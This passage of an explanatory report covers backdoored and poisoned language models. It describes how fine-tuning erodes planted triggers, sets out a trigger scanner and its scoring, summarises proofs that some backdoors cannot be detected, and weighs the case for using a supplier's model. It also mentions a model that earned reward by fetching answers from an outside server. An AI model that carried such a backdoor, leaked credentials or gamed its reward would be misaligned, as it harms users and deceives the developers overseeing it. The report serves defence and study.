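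Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour needed far less data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 German questions with English answers brought the success rate of the language-switching backdoor below 30%. To choose such examples, the developer would have to suspect a problem with language switching but would not need to know the trigger.

Clean pretraining also made the Pythia backdoor harder to find. Right after poisoning, strings similar to the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor too. These false activations quickly became rare as clean pretraining continued, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly.

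### Scanning for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that looks for the trigger using only the model's files. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, and doesn't need a clean copy of the model. The method relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their fine-tuning. It has four steps:

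1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. The model often reproduces examples from its fine-tuning data, including poisoned ones that contain the trigger. The scanner collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments, then takes those from the largest group.
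3. **Score possible triggers.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one before some ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten most suspicious sequences.
4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor:

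score = γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each sign, and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, where attention is how strongly the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the rest of the prompt attended only weakly to them, so A is low for a real trigger.

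H is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces the model to repeat a fixed phrase makes the next token almost certain, so entropy falls. (H also includes corrections that rule out candidates which merely make the model stop or repeat one token.)

D is the average log probability that the model, with a candidate trigger in the prompt, assigns to the tokens it would write without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes the normal answer unlikely. Bullwinkel and colleagues derive this term from the KL divergence between the model's normal and triggered answers. The scanner therefore uses the same kind of measure as the KL penalty, but it compares one model with and without the candidate, while the penalty compares two models.

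The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed phrase after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. Most misses happened because the trigger was lost among the extracted fragments or did not rank among the ten best candidates.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time.

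Inexact triggers can sometimes activate a backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure programs. Partial triggers also worked on many of the fixed-phrase models. This makes scanning easier, but an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The Pythia results suggest that ordinary clean training can have a similar effect, which is a reason to scan a model before fine-tuning it.

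The researchers designed the scanner for fixed triggers that a model learned through SFT, but other kinds of trigger are possible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists long text templates, topics, cues that work across languages, and numerical vectors that correspond to no written text. The female names in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments are another example, because no single string represents the whole category.

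The final step also needs a suitable test for the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Suppose the scanner recovered the "harvest build" comment from the fruit-naming assistant. The resulting programs would differ from one another and contain no security flaws, so neither test would be likely to flag the model. The developer would need to read the programs or add a test for the strange names.

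### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't remove all uncertainty about whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe. Its theorems concern classifiers, which assign each input to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. The attacker trains the classifier and keeps a secret key, which they can use to change the decision on any input by altering that input slightly.

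One theorem covers testers who can only submit inputs to a classifier and see its outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no such tester can find, in a practical amount of time, even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. An input that triggers the backdoor must contain the equivalent of a valid signature, so finding one by trial and error is as hard as forging a signature.

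The same idea would work for a language model that a developer can use only through an online interface. If the developer has the weights, the backdoor isn't guaranteed to stay hidden, because the developer might notice the part of the model that checks the signature.

Another theorem covers testers who have both the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a much simpler type of model. Such a model computes many random features from the input (random Fourier features) and learns only how to combine them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a related result for certain random networks with one hidden layer. These theorems don't cover transformers, the networks behind today's language models, so they don't show that a downloaded language model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

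In the random-feature construction, the attacker follows the normal training procedure on untampered data and changes only how they choose the random numbers. A complete and accurate record of the data would therefore not reveal the backdoor. A developer would also need assurance that the supplier had chosen the random numbers honestly.

Both theorems assume an attacker who controls the training process and designs the backdoor with cryptography, so they don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. An outsider who can only place poisoned documents on the web has much less control. The backdoors in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests also left traces that a scanner could find.

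### What a developer can conclude from each check

A small reported KL means that the policy and the reference behave similarly on the prompts used to measure it. If the developer has tested the reference thoroughly on such prompts, the results should mostly apply to the policy too. But KL doesn't measure whether the reference was safe, and an average over ordinary prompts can be small even when the two models differ greatly on rare prompts that contain a trigger.

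The choice of KL estimator also matters. Suppose the reference uses fruit names in 99% of triggered files and training has reduced the policy's rate to 1%. The true KL on those files, counting only the choice of name, is about 4.5 nats. The estimator that Cursor describes as common in open-source training programs gives 3.6 for each sensible name and 93 for each fruit name. It is right on average, but a small sample with no fruit names would underestimate the KL at 3.6. The simple difference in log probabilities, which Cursor uses, gives 4.6 for a sensible name and −4.6 for a fruit name, so its estimates vary about a tenth as much.

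A clean behavioural test is evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary use. If a model gives no harmful answers to 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, it probably answers fewer than 0.03% of such prompts harmfully. This is valuable evidence against a broad disposition that the test can recognise, but weak evidence against a backdoor, because the test is unlikely to include its trigger.

Zhan and colleagues' 7B coding agent still had its backdoor after reinforcement learning but misbehaved on none of the 100 clean inputs. Benchmark scores can also fail to reveal poisoning. After Souly and colleagues poisoned the Pythia model, its scores on eight benchmarks were within one percentage point of the clean model's. Developers should repeat behavioural tests after training, since reinforcement learning can bring out a planted behaviour that was almost invisible before.

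A clean scan lowers the probability of the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a model has a backdoor at 1%, and half of this risk comes from fixed triggers like those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests. If the scanner detects 88% of these and none of the others, a clean result reduces the total risk to about 0.56%. Most of the remaining risk comes from backdoors the scanner can't detect. A clean scan also provides no evidence about dispositions that have no trigger, such as flattery.

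A positive result can be much more conclusive. If the scanner produces a string that reliably makes the model misbehave, the developer can test that string directly and will then have the trigger that several of the repair methods require.

**Documented training data** lets a developer look for suspicious sources and repeated strings, and rule out some attacks if the record is complete. But random inspection is unlikely to find a few hundred poisoned documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset for Souly and colleagues' 13B model would have contained about 260 million documents, and a random sample of 10,000 would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Automated searches can cover the whole dataset, but the developer needs some idea of what to look for.

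The record also needs to identify any models that wrote training examples, because subliminal learning can pass on a disposition through examples that show no sign of it.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to look for such traits without knowing what they are. The suspect model writes several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of its base model on each. The skills needed differ from task to task, whereas a trait that affects everything the model writes should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method estimates the direction of this shared change as

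u ∝ S⁻¹ · m

Here m is the average weight change over the datasets, and the matrix S describes how the changes vary from one dataset to another. Applying S⁻¹ reduces the contribution of directions in which the changes vary a lot, such as those for particular skills. The developer then exaggerates the change along u and checks the model's answers for anything unusual.

Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in this way from a 7B Qwen model and could suppress them with little effect on task performance. The method produces a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires the suspect model's base model. It might reveal a broad disposition that a trigger scan would miss, but it is unlikely to find a narrow backdoor, which changes little of what the model writes when the trigger is absent.

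### The case for using the model anyway

No combination of these checks can prove that a model is clean. But refusing to use any unproven model would be expensive and would not remove the risk, because a developer who pretrains a new model on public web text may also pick up poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets give attackers more places to insert such documents, while the number needed stays nearly constant. Training from scratch does remove the risk of a dishonest supplier and gives the developer control over the data and training process.

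The cost depends on how much of the work the supplier has done. Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. By that estimate, repeating the supplier's share would have increased Cursor's computation by about a third. The estimate leaves out the data, expertise and failed experiments behind a successful model. The relative cost would be far higher for a company that does only a little fine-tuning.

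An established model also has useful behaviour that a developer can measure. When Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repair, it solved 65.1% of the tasks, while Composer 2 solved 73.7%. A less capable reference with a better-documented history could make the final model worse at its task and possibly less safe on ordinary prompts.

The developer's own SFT may weaken a backdoor before the KL penalty has any effect, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' agents. If the developer then uses the model after SFT as the reference for reinforcement learning, the penalty pulls the model towards the lower rate of misbehaviour. If the trigger appears in training and β is 0.1, reducing misbehaviour to 0.1% would take a reward gap of about 0.55 with a reference that misbehaves 20% of the time, and 1.15 with one that misbehaves 99% of the time. Using the supplier's original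 weights as the reference would lose this advantage.

Backdoors do not always erode, since attackers can make them more durable and some survive ordinary SFT almost intact. Even a low rate of remaining misbehavior can matter. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task, their 7B agent still misbehaved on 2 of 100 inputs after all of its training. An attacker with 50 independent attempts at that rate would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

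The acceptable level of risk depends on what the model can do once deployed. An occasional bad answer from a model that summarises public documents is easier to tolerate than a leaked password from a coding agent. Restricting an agent's access can reduce the harm from an undetected backdoor. For example, Cursor routes internet traffic from its training environments through a service that enforces rules on requests and removes sensitive information from their headers.

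If such rules blocked unknown servers, they could also prevent the kind of amplification that Lai and colleagues observed, in which a model earned more reward by getting answers from an outside server. Keeping the restriction after release could stop an agent from sending credentials to an attacker, but not from writing insecure code.
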